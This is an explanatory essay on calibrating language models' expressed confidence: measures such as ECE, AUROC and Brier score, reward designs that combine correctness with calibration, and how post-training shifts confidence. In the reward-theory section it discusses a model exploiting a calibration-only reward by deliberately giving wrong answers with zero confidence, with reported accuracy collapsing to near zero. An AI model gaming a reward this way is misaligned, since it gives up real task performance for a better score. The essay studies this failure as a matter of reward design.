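# Can a language model's expressed confidence be trained independently of its answers?

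## What calibration, confidence and independence mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. When it answers a question, it can also state how likely the answer is to be right, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "almost certain". People and programs use these estimates to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or pass the question to someone else, so an estimate that is too high can do real damage. An obvious remedy is to train the model's estimates without changing its answers. Whether that can work depends partly on what we mean by the model's confidence, because there are several ways to measure it and they often give different results.

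In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked a language model a trivia question about the name for a hare's nest, which is "form". A model that answers correctly might assign "form" a probability of 55% in its output distribution. If asked the question ten times, it might give that answer eight times, with some variation in wording. If asked how sure it is, it might write 95%. These numbers are invented, but gaps this wide are common. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models under varied prompts, reports mean stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability on the same questions.

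### Where the three figures come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the model's answer depends partly on chance. Before each draw, the software divides every logit by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, which increases the role of chance. Fitting the temperature so that the probabilities match success rates is called temperature scaling. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

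*Token probability* is the probability that this distribution gives to the answer the model produces. A one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, has only one probability, but longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of their tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoid this by taking the geometric mean, here 0.6. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take the ordinary average, 0.65.

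The text before the answer matters much more than the averaging rule. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Written reasoning has a similar effect. A model's reasoning has usually determined the answer some paragraphs before the final answer line, and Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities they measured on that line to this.

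*Output consistency* is how concentrated a model's answers are when someone asks the same question many times at a temperature above zero. The simplest measure is the share of answers that agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings, so different wordings of the same idea count as one answer. If a model answers without reasoning first and is sampled at temperature one, the share of samples with an exact wording approaches the probability of that wording as the number of samples grows. Consistency and token probability are therefore closely related, but they differ when several wordings count as one answer, or when the model reasons its way to an answer by a different route in each sample. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since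 a model that has learned a common misconception will tend to repeat it.

*Stated confidence* is the probability or confidence phrase that a model writes about its own answer. Papers usually call it verbalized or verbal confidence. The model generates it token by token like any other text, and it can depend heavily on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats. One was a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Another offered a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. With this scoring, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet when a model had written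 90 or higher for a question, it passed on that question 26.8% of the time. The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, and larger models may well be more consistent.

Stated confidence can also be too low. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose between two ways to trigger a sneeze. It picked the right one (look towards sunlight) on repeated attempts, so its output consistency was high, but its answer included "not completely confident" and "I think".

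Two other common measures are P(True) and probes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". P(True) is therefore the probability of a token that judges the answer, not the probability of the answer itself. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity, typically to predict whether an answer is right.

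Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of these measures through the same conversations, in which a user replied to a model's first answer by asking again, agreeing or objecting. With Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy was flat or rising. Token probability often rose on the same turns. P(True) barely moved, except when the user talked the model out of a right answer with a plausible wrong one, where it dropped by 0.85 on average. Tran concludes that measures which respond to different things cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Much of this evidence comes from one model of modest size, but it is enough to show that a report of training a model's confidence is incomplete unless it specifies which measure was trained.

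### Calibration is one virtue and discrimination another

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers group answers with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which 0 is the best possible score.

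Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It states 90% confidence in ten of its answers and 60% in the other ten, and six are right in each group. Its confidence is 0.30 higher than its accuracy in the first group and equal to it in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of 0.30 and 0, which is 0.15.

Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half. In the example, twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs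 and the lower in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 48 out of 96, or an AUROC of 0.5, which is the same as chance, so the two confidence levels carry no information about which answers to trust.

If the model instead writes 60% every time, ECE falls to 0 because the model is right 60% of the time, but the figures are as uninformative as before. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can push ECE towards zero by predicting its overall accuracy.

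The Brier score, which is harder to game, is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no upper limit, while the Brier score for a single answer is at most 1.

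Here are four ways of attaching confidence to the same twenty answers, twelve of them right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers (six right), 60% on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 30% on ten (three right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |
| 99% on ten answers (nine right), 70% on ten (three right) | 0.245 | 0.81 | 0.234 |

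The bottom row has the worst ECE but still beats a flat 60% on the Brier score, because it gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. Someone who knows how the model overstates its confidence can read 99% as 90% and 70% as 30%, which recovers the row above. A flat 60% can't be corrected this way because every answer gets the same figure. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, so rescaling that preserves the order cannot change it. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, so the different context reordered the answers as well as shifting the numbers.

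Both kinds of failure occur in practice. On a test of multi-step questions, Damani and colleagues found that the token probability of a reasoning model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any measure they compared, but an ECE of 0.36. Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than output consistency (0.037 against 0.070), but after calibration the stated figures clustered near the overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and test they never passed 50%. Consistency separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well by the measure Ghosh and colleagues used, and it had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A fall in ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether training has made a model's stated confidence more informative or only moved it closer to the model's overall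 success rate.

### Four senses of "independent"

Training for confidence is added to training for answers, which mostly uses two methods. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the two stages reward modelling and fine-tuning. The language model is therefore optimised for a learned estimate of what people like.

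Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under this name, a response earns a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. RLVR works only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as a complement to RLHF. The basic RLVR reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it doesn't depend on stated confidence unless a designer adds a term for it.

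Against this background, the claim that confidence is independent of answers can mean at least four things:

- *Separate control*: someone can change the stated confidence while the answers stay the same.
- *Separate rewards*: training scores the answer by one rule and the confidence by another.
- *Separate computation*: the network works out the confidence in a different part from the one that settles the answer.
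- *Separate information*: the confidence carries information about correctness that the answer probabilities lack.

Separate control is the sense closest to the practical question, but it doesn't require a separate assessment of the answer. Suppose a model copies its token probability into words, and an engineer fine-tunes it to write a figure 20 points lower. The answers stay the same while the figures drop, so control is separate. But the confidence still comes from the signal that produced the answer, and a reader who already had the token probabilities would learn nothing from it. Computation should count as separate only if the network assesses the answer in a different place. Here the network must subtract the 20 points somewhere, but it is only rewording an assessment it already had, and if that counted, so would any change of wording. Separate control doesn't even require the confidence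 to be informative, since a model could be trained to write the flat 60% after every answer, and that figure would carry no information.

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so a confidence figure that follows an answer cannot influence that answer within the same reply. However, a reward that applies only to the confidence figure can still change later answers, because training changes the model's weights and the same weights produce both. If the model discusses its doubts before it answers, training can also affect the answer through that text. Rewarding confidence separately therefore does not guarantee that training can change it without changing the answers. Computing it separately does not guarantee this either, unless the parts of the model that produce the confidence and the answers share nothing that training alters.

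Confidence can be trained without changing the answers if a separate model produces it. As a point of comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right, and left the first model unchanged. This requires training and running two large models, and the confidence doesn't come from the model that answers. The harder and more interesting question is whether confidence can be trained independently when a single set of weights produces both the confidence and the answers.

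We also need a standard for saying that the answers stay the same. Equal accuracy is a loose standard, because a model can get twelve of twenty questions right before training and a different twelve right afterwards. Comparing the answers one by one is stricter. Comparing the whole distribution from which the model samples is stricter still, since its top answer can stay the same while the probability of that answer falls.

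None of this settles whether one can train a model's answers without changing its expressed confidence. Calibration depends on both confidence and accuracy, so better answers can worsen calibration even when confidence stays the same, whereas new confidence figures don't affect accuracy unless the answers also change. For example, if the model that writes 60% every time improves from 60% to 80% accuracy and still writes 60%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20.

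### First-order and second-order confidence

Research on whether confidence uses separate information began earlier in the study of the brain than in machine learning. People often notice a mistake straight after making it, without being told. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that this error monitoring and ordinary confidence both rely on processing that continues after the decision. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe what kind of system can detect its own errors in this way.

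Their example is a person who watches a display and judges whether it is moving left or right. The true direction has the value −1 for left and +1 for right. The person's brain receives a noisy reading X of that value, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a *first-order* system, the same reading also determines the confidence. If the noise has variance σ² and both directions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true direction is "right" is 1/(1 + e^(−2X/σ²)). This is above one half exactly when the person answers "right", so confidence in the chosen answer can never fall below 50%. For example, if the truth is "left" but the reading is +0.05, then with σ = 1 the person answers "right" with 52% confidence. A first-order system can't judge that the answer it just gave was wrong, because any evidence favouring the other answer would have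 changed the answer.

In a *second-order* system, confidence draws on another reading, related to the decision reading but not identical to it. Suppose the decision reading is positive, so the person answers "right", but the second reading is −1.5. If both have σ = 1 and their noise is unrelated, the chance of "right" based on the second reading alone is about 5%. A system with this much noise answers correctly 84% of the time, so a good judge will also count the answer "right" as some evidence for "right", which raises the chance to about 21%. The person now thinks their own answer is probably wrong. This ability to doubt one's own answer fades as the two readings become more alike, and when they coincide the system is first-order again.

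Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, the postdecisional model, in which confidence combines the unchanged signal behind the decision with new evidence. The new evidence can also push confidence below 50%. Recognizing an error therefore requires some evaluation beyond the signal that chose the answer, and people discussing language models usually use "second-order" for any such evaluation.

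*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. A language model's first-order signal is its token probability. Under greedy decoding, the model produces whatever scores highest, so a confidence report based only on this signal would always rank the chosen answer first. The reported confidence could still be low, because the 50% floor does not apply when a question has thousands of possible answers and the most likely one may have a probability of 10%.

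The argument assumes greedy decoding. A model that samples will sometimes produce an answer with a probability of 20% when another had 50%, and then the probabilities alone would show that another answer was more likely. Greedy decoding can occasionally miss the most likely complete answer too, because it chooses the most likely token at each step. Apart from these exceptions, a model that gives an answer and then, with no new input, judges a different one more probable must be using something besides the probabilities that produced the answer. Experiments inside the network suggest that stated confidence does draw on more than token probability, so some existing models may already use such separate information.

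## What reward theory says about training confidence and answers together

The most direct way to train stated confidence is to score it. A program checks each answer, computes the Brier score of the confidence stated with it, and rewards the model for a low score. But the model also produces the answer, so training can lower the score by changing either the answer or the confidence.

If a model honestly reports its confidence, so that its stated confidence q equals its true chance p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21, and one with a 20% chance has 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the model is rewarded more for the worse answer. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores a perfect 0, which only an answer certain to be right can match. Answers certain to be wrong are also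 easy to find, since the model can write "Unknown" or nothing at all. The Brier score is still proper, but this only guarantees that honest confidence is optimal for a given answer, not that the model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four question sets with a reward based only on the Brier score. Its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four. Accuracy can also fall when confidence means agreement between samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) analyses a reward that is high when right answers agree with the other samples and wrong answers do not. If no two samples agree and only one is right, the right one earns the least, and training makes it less likely.

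### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². The 70% answer now earns 0.49 on average and the 20% answer 0.04. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. They also prove that, when confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

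To see why one point is enough, let S(q,1) and S(q,0) be the losses for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q, and let λ be the points for a right answer. The expected reward at the honest report is

W(p) = λp − pS(p,1) − (1 − p)S(p,0).

A better answer raises p and also raises the honest figure. The change in the figure has no effect at the margin, because the honest figure is already the best one for that p. This leaves W′(p) = λ − [S(p,1) − S(p,0)], so a better answer never earns less, provided that S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ λ for every p. For the Brier score the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. (The published proof has sign errors in its middle lines, but it reaches the correct condition.)

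If this difference has an upper limit, some finite λ is large enough. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because the loss for a right answer is −ln q, which grows without bound as q approaches 0. With one point for correctness, an answer honestly labelled 50% earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong and honestly labelled 0% earns 0. The table compares expected rewards for honestly labelled answers.

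| Chance of being right | Minus Brier only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberate error earns more reward on average than an honest attempt unless the attempt has more than a 65% chance of being correct. With a doubled Brier penalty, the break-even point is 50%. The doubled score is still bounded, but a one-point bonus for a correct answer is too small to remove the incentive for deliberate errors.

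Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to any reward f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, so the bonus for being right can depend on confidence. Honest reporting requires f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c to be equal and never positive. The gap f(c) − g(c) therefore never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that a right answer stated at 0% earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated at 0%. Correctness minus Brier meets this condition with a tie, since both answers earn 0. The log version fails because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. It meets the condition if the designer restricts confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 and divides the log term by ln 202, about 5.3.

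These conditions only roughly predict what training does, because a reward that violates them doesn't always damage the answers and one that meets them can still do so. Damani and colleagues saw the log version collapse to 0% accuracy in a deliberately uncertain guessing game, but it reached 59.5% on multi-step questions. Tan and colleagues tested the doubled Brier penalty on multi-step questions from which they had removed some of the source passages. Compared with a correctness-only reward, it cut accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and more than halved it on hard ones, from 21.0% to 9.6%. This fits the theory, since giving up earns more reward where success is unlikely. On the BigMath problems, however, the same penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. One reward that meets every condition left accuracy at 33% on easy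 problems from another mathematics set, against 53% for correctness alone.

### Why a good optimum may be hard to reach

Theorem 1 concerns the best outcome on a single question for a model that can choose any answer and knows how likely the grader is to mark it correct, rightly or wrongly. Training, however, makes many small changes to one set of weights used for every question, and the combined reward can affect the answers during that process.

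At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. When the reward is for correctness alone, the difference is always 1. A model that states 95% confidence therefore earns 1.9 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, while a model that states 10% earns only 0.2 more. So as a model learns to express low confidence on hard questions, it also gains less reward from solving them. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, notes that in the extreme case the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest for a wrong one. It suggests that this may make learning sensitive to the training data. The study tries multiplying the Brier term by one third, which keeps the difference at two thirds or more, and also proposes a reward with a guaranteed margin between right and wrong answers.

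The p² curve can also change which questions the model improves on. Raising the chance of success from 20% to 40% adds 0.12 to the expected combined reward, while raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.36. Under a correctness-only reward, each improvement adds 0.2. A model with enough capacity would make both improvements, but a model that can make only one would get more combined reward from the second. The best answer to each question is the same under both rewards, but if no available model gives the best answer to every question, the model that scores highest can differ between them.

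### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use gradients to argue that accuracy and calibration conflict more directly. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the objective fastest.

For a single question, let R(y) be 1 if output y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to that output. The model's accuracy is A = E[R(y)] and its mean confidence is C = E[φ(y)], both averaged over the outputs it might produce. The first objective is A, and the second is −ℓ(C, A), where ℓ is a loss that grows as C rises above A, such as (C − A)². Ma and colleagues assume that the model is overconfident (C > A) and that confidence and correctness have a positive covariance, so right outputs tend to have higher confidence.

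The proof starts with the gradients of A and C, which are E[R(y)g(y)] and E[φ(y)g(y)], where g(y) is the gradient of the log-probability of output y. Since C is too high, reducing it reduces the loss, so the gradient of the calibration objective is a negative multiple of the gradient of C. Ma and colleagues then compare the gradients using the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the output probabilities. In this metric, the inner product of the gradients of A and C is the covariance of R and φ, exactly so if training can adjust the probability of each output separately. The covariance is positive by assumption, so the inner product of the gradients of the two objectives is negative. Intuitively, right outputs have higher confidence, so producing fewer of them is one way to reduce mean confidence.

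This is compatible with Theorem 1. At the optimum of the combined reward, the model is no longer overconfident, so the proposition's first assumption fails. The proposition applies on the way to that optimum, while the model is still overconfident and the fastest step for calibration can undo some progress on accuracy. But some step still improves both objectives unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For stated confidence, such a step would keep the answer and make a lower confidence figure more likely.

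There is also a gap in the argument. When Ma and colleagues differentiate the calibration loss, they hold the accuracy A inside it fixed, although A depends on the same weights. Take a model that gives a right output at 95% confidence half the time and a wrong output at 90% otherwise. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its mean confidence is 0.925. If one percentage point of probability moves from the wrong output to the right one, confidence rises by 0.0005 but accuracy rises by 0.01, so calibration improves. This isn't a quirk of the example. If A can vary and the loss is (C − A)², the inner product becomes

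2(C − A)[Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)].

Since R is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals the variance of R times the difference between mean confidence on right outputs and mean confidence on wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the inner product is never negative for an overconfident model.

Whether the conflict arises therefore depends on the reward. Suppose the reward compares the confidence stated in each output with the model's success rate on that question, measured before the update. If every stated confidence is above this rate, lower confidence earns more whether the answer is right or wrong, and the conflict appears as Ma and colleagues describe. Damani and colleagues instead compare each stated confidence with whether its own answer is correct. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 for the right output and 0.81 for the wrong one, so the calibration term also favours the right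 answer. If right and wrong outputs state the same confidence, this term favours the wrong answer only when that confidence is below 50%. Under this reward, the risk to answers comes mainly from low confidence on hard questions, and overconfidence strengthens the incentive to be right.

### Separate rewards still act on shared weights

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to train answers and confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence figure. For each question, the training algorithm samples a group of outputs and compares each output's reward with the group average. The scaled difference is called the advantage, and a positive advantage makes the tokens it applies to more likely. In joint training, one advantage applies to the whole output. Ma and colleagues compute one advantage for correctness and another for confidence, and use masks to apply each only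 to its own part of the output. If the answer is right but the confidence figure is far off, the model is then rewarded for the answer and penalized for the figure.

Masks remove the incentive to answer wrongly, because a good calibration score no longer makes the answer that earned it more likely. When Damani and colleagues applied a Brier-only reward to whole outputs, accuracy fell to 0%. It stayed at 62.0% when they applied the reward only to the confidence figure and the written analysis before it.

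Ma and colleagues also offer a theorem that separate training finds the right confidence without interfering with the answers. The claim about finding the right confidence follows from the definition of a proper score. If the model is right on a fraction p of its attempts at a question, its best average confidence is p. The claim about not interfering with the answers assumes that training optimises the confidence independently of them, which is the point in dispute.

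The theorem also requires a strictly proper score, and Tan and colleagues point out that the reward Ma and colleagues use isn't one. It penalises the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target halfway between the answer's own outcome and the group's success rate. The group rate makes the target less noisy than a single right-or-wrong outcome. But the confidence that minimises expected absolute error is the median of the target, which can differ from its mean. Suppose a model gets a question right 75% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 87.5% for right answers and 37.5% for wrong ones, so the best confidence to state is 87.5%. If the reward used the squared difference from the same target, the best confidence would be 75%. Ma and colleagues still report good calibration in practice.

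The larger problem is that both rewards still update the same weights. A small update that rewards only the confidence figure moves the weights along the gradient of that figure's log-probability. This changes an answer token's log-probability by roughly the step size times the inner product of that gradient and the gradient of the answer token's log-probability. Masks don't make this inner product zero. It can be positive or negative, so confidence training may help or harm answers, and the theory doesn't determine which. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies similar masks to the reasoning and actions of tool-using agents, acknowledges that the masks don't make the two abilities independent, partly because the model chooses its actions after reading its own reasoning.

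In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection about confidence. To avoid the problem, they train the model only on answers and train a small separate network to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. On five mathematics tests, accuracy was 9.9 percentage points lower with joint training than with this arrangement, and 5.0 points lower with masked training. This order would make sense if masks remove only part of the interference. But Ma and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with the same masked method, so the size of the effect is unsettled. The separate network also doesn't improve the model's own stated confidence.

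### Does training on correctness alone force certainty?

Designers add a confidence reward partly because models trained only on correctness tend to become overconfident. Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from the training objective. For one question, expected accuracy is the total probability of the correct outputs. It is linear in the output probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where one output has probability 1. They conclude that every optimum puts all probability on a single output, unless the reward includes an entropy term, which favors spreading probability more evenly.

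The conclusion is too strong. If three outputs are right, giving each a probability of one third also yields perfect accuracy. The longer proof in the paper's appendix shows that any distribution over right outputs is equally good, so putting all the probability on one of them is just one of many optima.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) attributes the concentration to how training samples outputs. Suppose two right outputs have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the algorithm draws eight samples. On average, the first appears 3.2 times and the second 1.6 times. Every right sample gets the same advantage, so the more common output gets more reinforcement and its lead grows in the next round. A right output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so it rarely gets any reinforcement. In a small simulation, three right outputs started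 with equal probabilities, and chance differences in the samples were enough to make one of them dominate.

With a small entropy term, the optimum gives right outputs equal probability and each wrong output only a tiny share. Another common safeguard penalises moving away from the original model's output distribution. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that such a penalty can't prevent concentration on one strategy if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and the standard penalty, KL divergence, has a weight of 0.01. The optimum then multiplies the original odds in favour of the better approach by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. If both approaches succeed equally often, the optimum keeps their original odds.

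A model that always answers a question correctly should be certain, so concentration on right outputs is not in itself overconfidence. Certainty is harmful on questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that the network's scores change smoothly from one question to similar ones, while correctness can change abruptly, so near-certainty can carry over to questions where the answer is wrong. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove that this happens often.

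Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, consider discrimination instead. They show that correctness-only training amounts to increasing the average gap in log-probability per token between right and wrong outputs to the same question. A large average gap doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Three pairs of outputs with gaps of +10, −1 and −1 have an average gap of about 2.7, but the wrong output ranks higher in two of them. If all three gaps were +1, the average would be only 1, but every pair would be in the right order. Wang and colleagues replace this linear objective with one that gives less weight to pairs that are already far apart in the right order. Their theorem shows only that correctness-only training isn't guaranteed to improve discrimination, although they describe the harm from it as inevitable.

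These arguments concern token probability and output consistency. A reward for correctness alone does not directly push stated confidence up or down. If stated confidence changes during such training, the change must come through the weights it shares with the answers or through the text that precedes the confidence figure.

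## How training for better answers changes confidence

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on stated confidence, so we can't tell from theory whether training on it raises or lowers that confidence. Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training give more direct evidence. Post-training turns a network that predicts text into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses (developers call this instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with replies), and continues with RLHF, RLVR or both. Confidence usually changes during post-training, but published comparisons differ on how much and in which direction.

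### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after RLHF. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave to each option letter with how often that option was right. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which is almost perfect. After RLHF, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times higher. However, Kadavath and colleagues had already found that fitting a single temperature could largely correct an RLHF model's calibration.

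*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints this plot and explains why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a training text x. This loss is the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability make up 70% of the training distribution but receive 90% of the model's total probability. If their probabilities are multiplied by a factor s and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. Training should therefore close the gap if the network can make this simple adjustment. The argument covers only one threshold, so it does not guarantee a low ECE,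 but it identifies a pressure towards calibration that neither RLHF nor RLVR supplies.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, so it should harm calibration less than training on preferences does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The paper measured confidence by how the model's answers were distributed over different meanings. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this kind of overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which training on comparisons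 concentrates probability on the preferred response, and this effect carries over to other questions.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the reverse. They started from LLaMA-7B and measured token probability on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, naming entities in Wikipedia passages and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, did the most harm, and the harm grew with more passes through the data. OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers, did less harm and improved calibration on MMLU during the first pass. When they then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model, calibration did not get significantly worse over three passes.

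The harm from instruction tuning is consistent with the argument about proper losses. A proper loss rewards calibration on the training texts, and a model trained several times on a small, repetitive set of texts can learn to predict them with near certainty without becoming more accurate elsewhere. The lack of harm from RLHF is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. LoRA also prevented most of the damage in their instruction-tuning runs, so the lack of harm may be due to LoRA rather than RLHF.

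Other comparisons show either no consistent effect or better calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning did not consistently change the calibration of models that handle both images and text. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 500 grade-school mathematics problems and reported an ECE of 0.65 for the pretrained model and 0.28 for the instruction-tuned one.

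### How the comparisons can all be right

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-4 after RLHF with the pretrained model, while Zhu and colleagues compared their RLHF model with one that instruction tuning had already made less well calibrated. If they had used pretrained LLaMA as the baseline, they too would have found worse calibration after RLHF.

The comparisons also use different question formats and different confidence measures, which can change independently. A model may be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but badly calibrated when solving a problem in prose. The chat format may also matter, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's.

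Post-training changes accuracy, which affects ECE even if confidence stays the same. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama3-8B to solve grade-school mathematics problems with written reasoning and to state its confidence. After RLHF, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the model's mean confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%, and its ECE fell because it got more problems right. AUROC was close to chance both before and after RLHF, at 0.51 and 0.52.

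Better answers alone could also explain the whole drop in ECE that Cataneo reports, from 0.65 to 0.28. If the pretrained model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.65 means that it got at most 35% of the problems right, while an ECE of 0.28 allows an accuracy of up to 72%. Cataneo doesn't state clearly which confidence measure the two figures use, so they are weak evidence about stated confidence.

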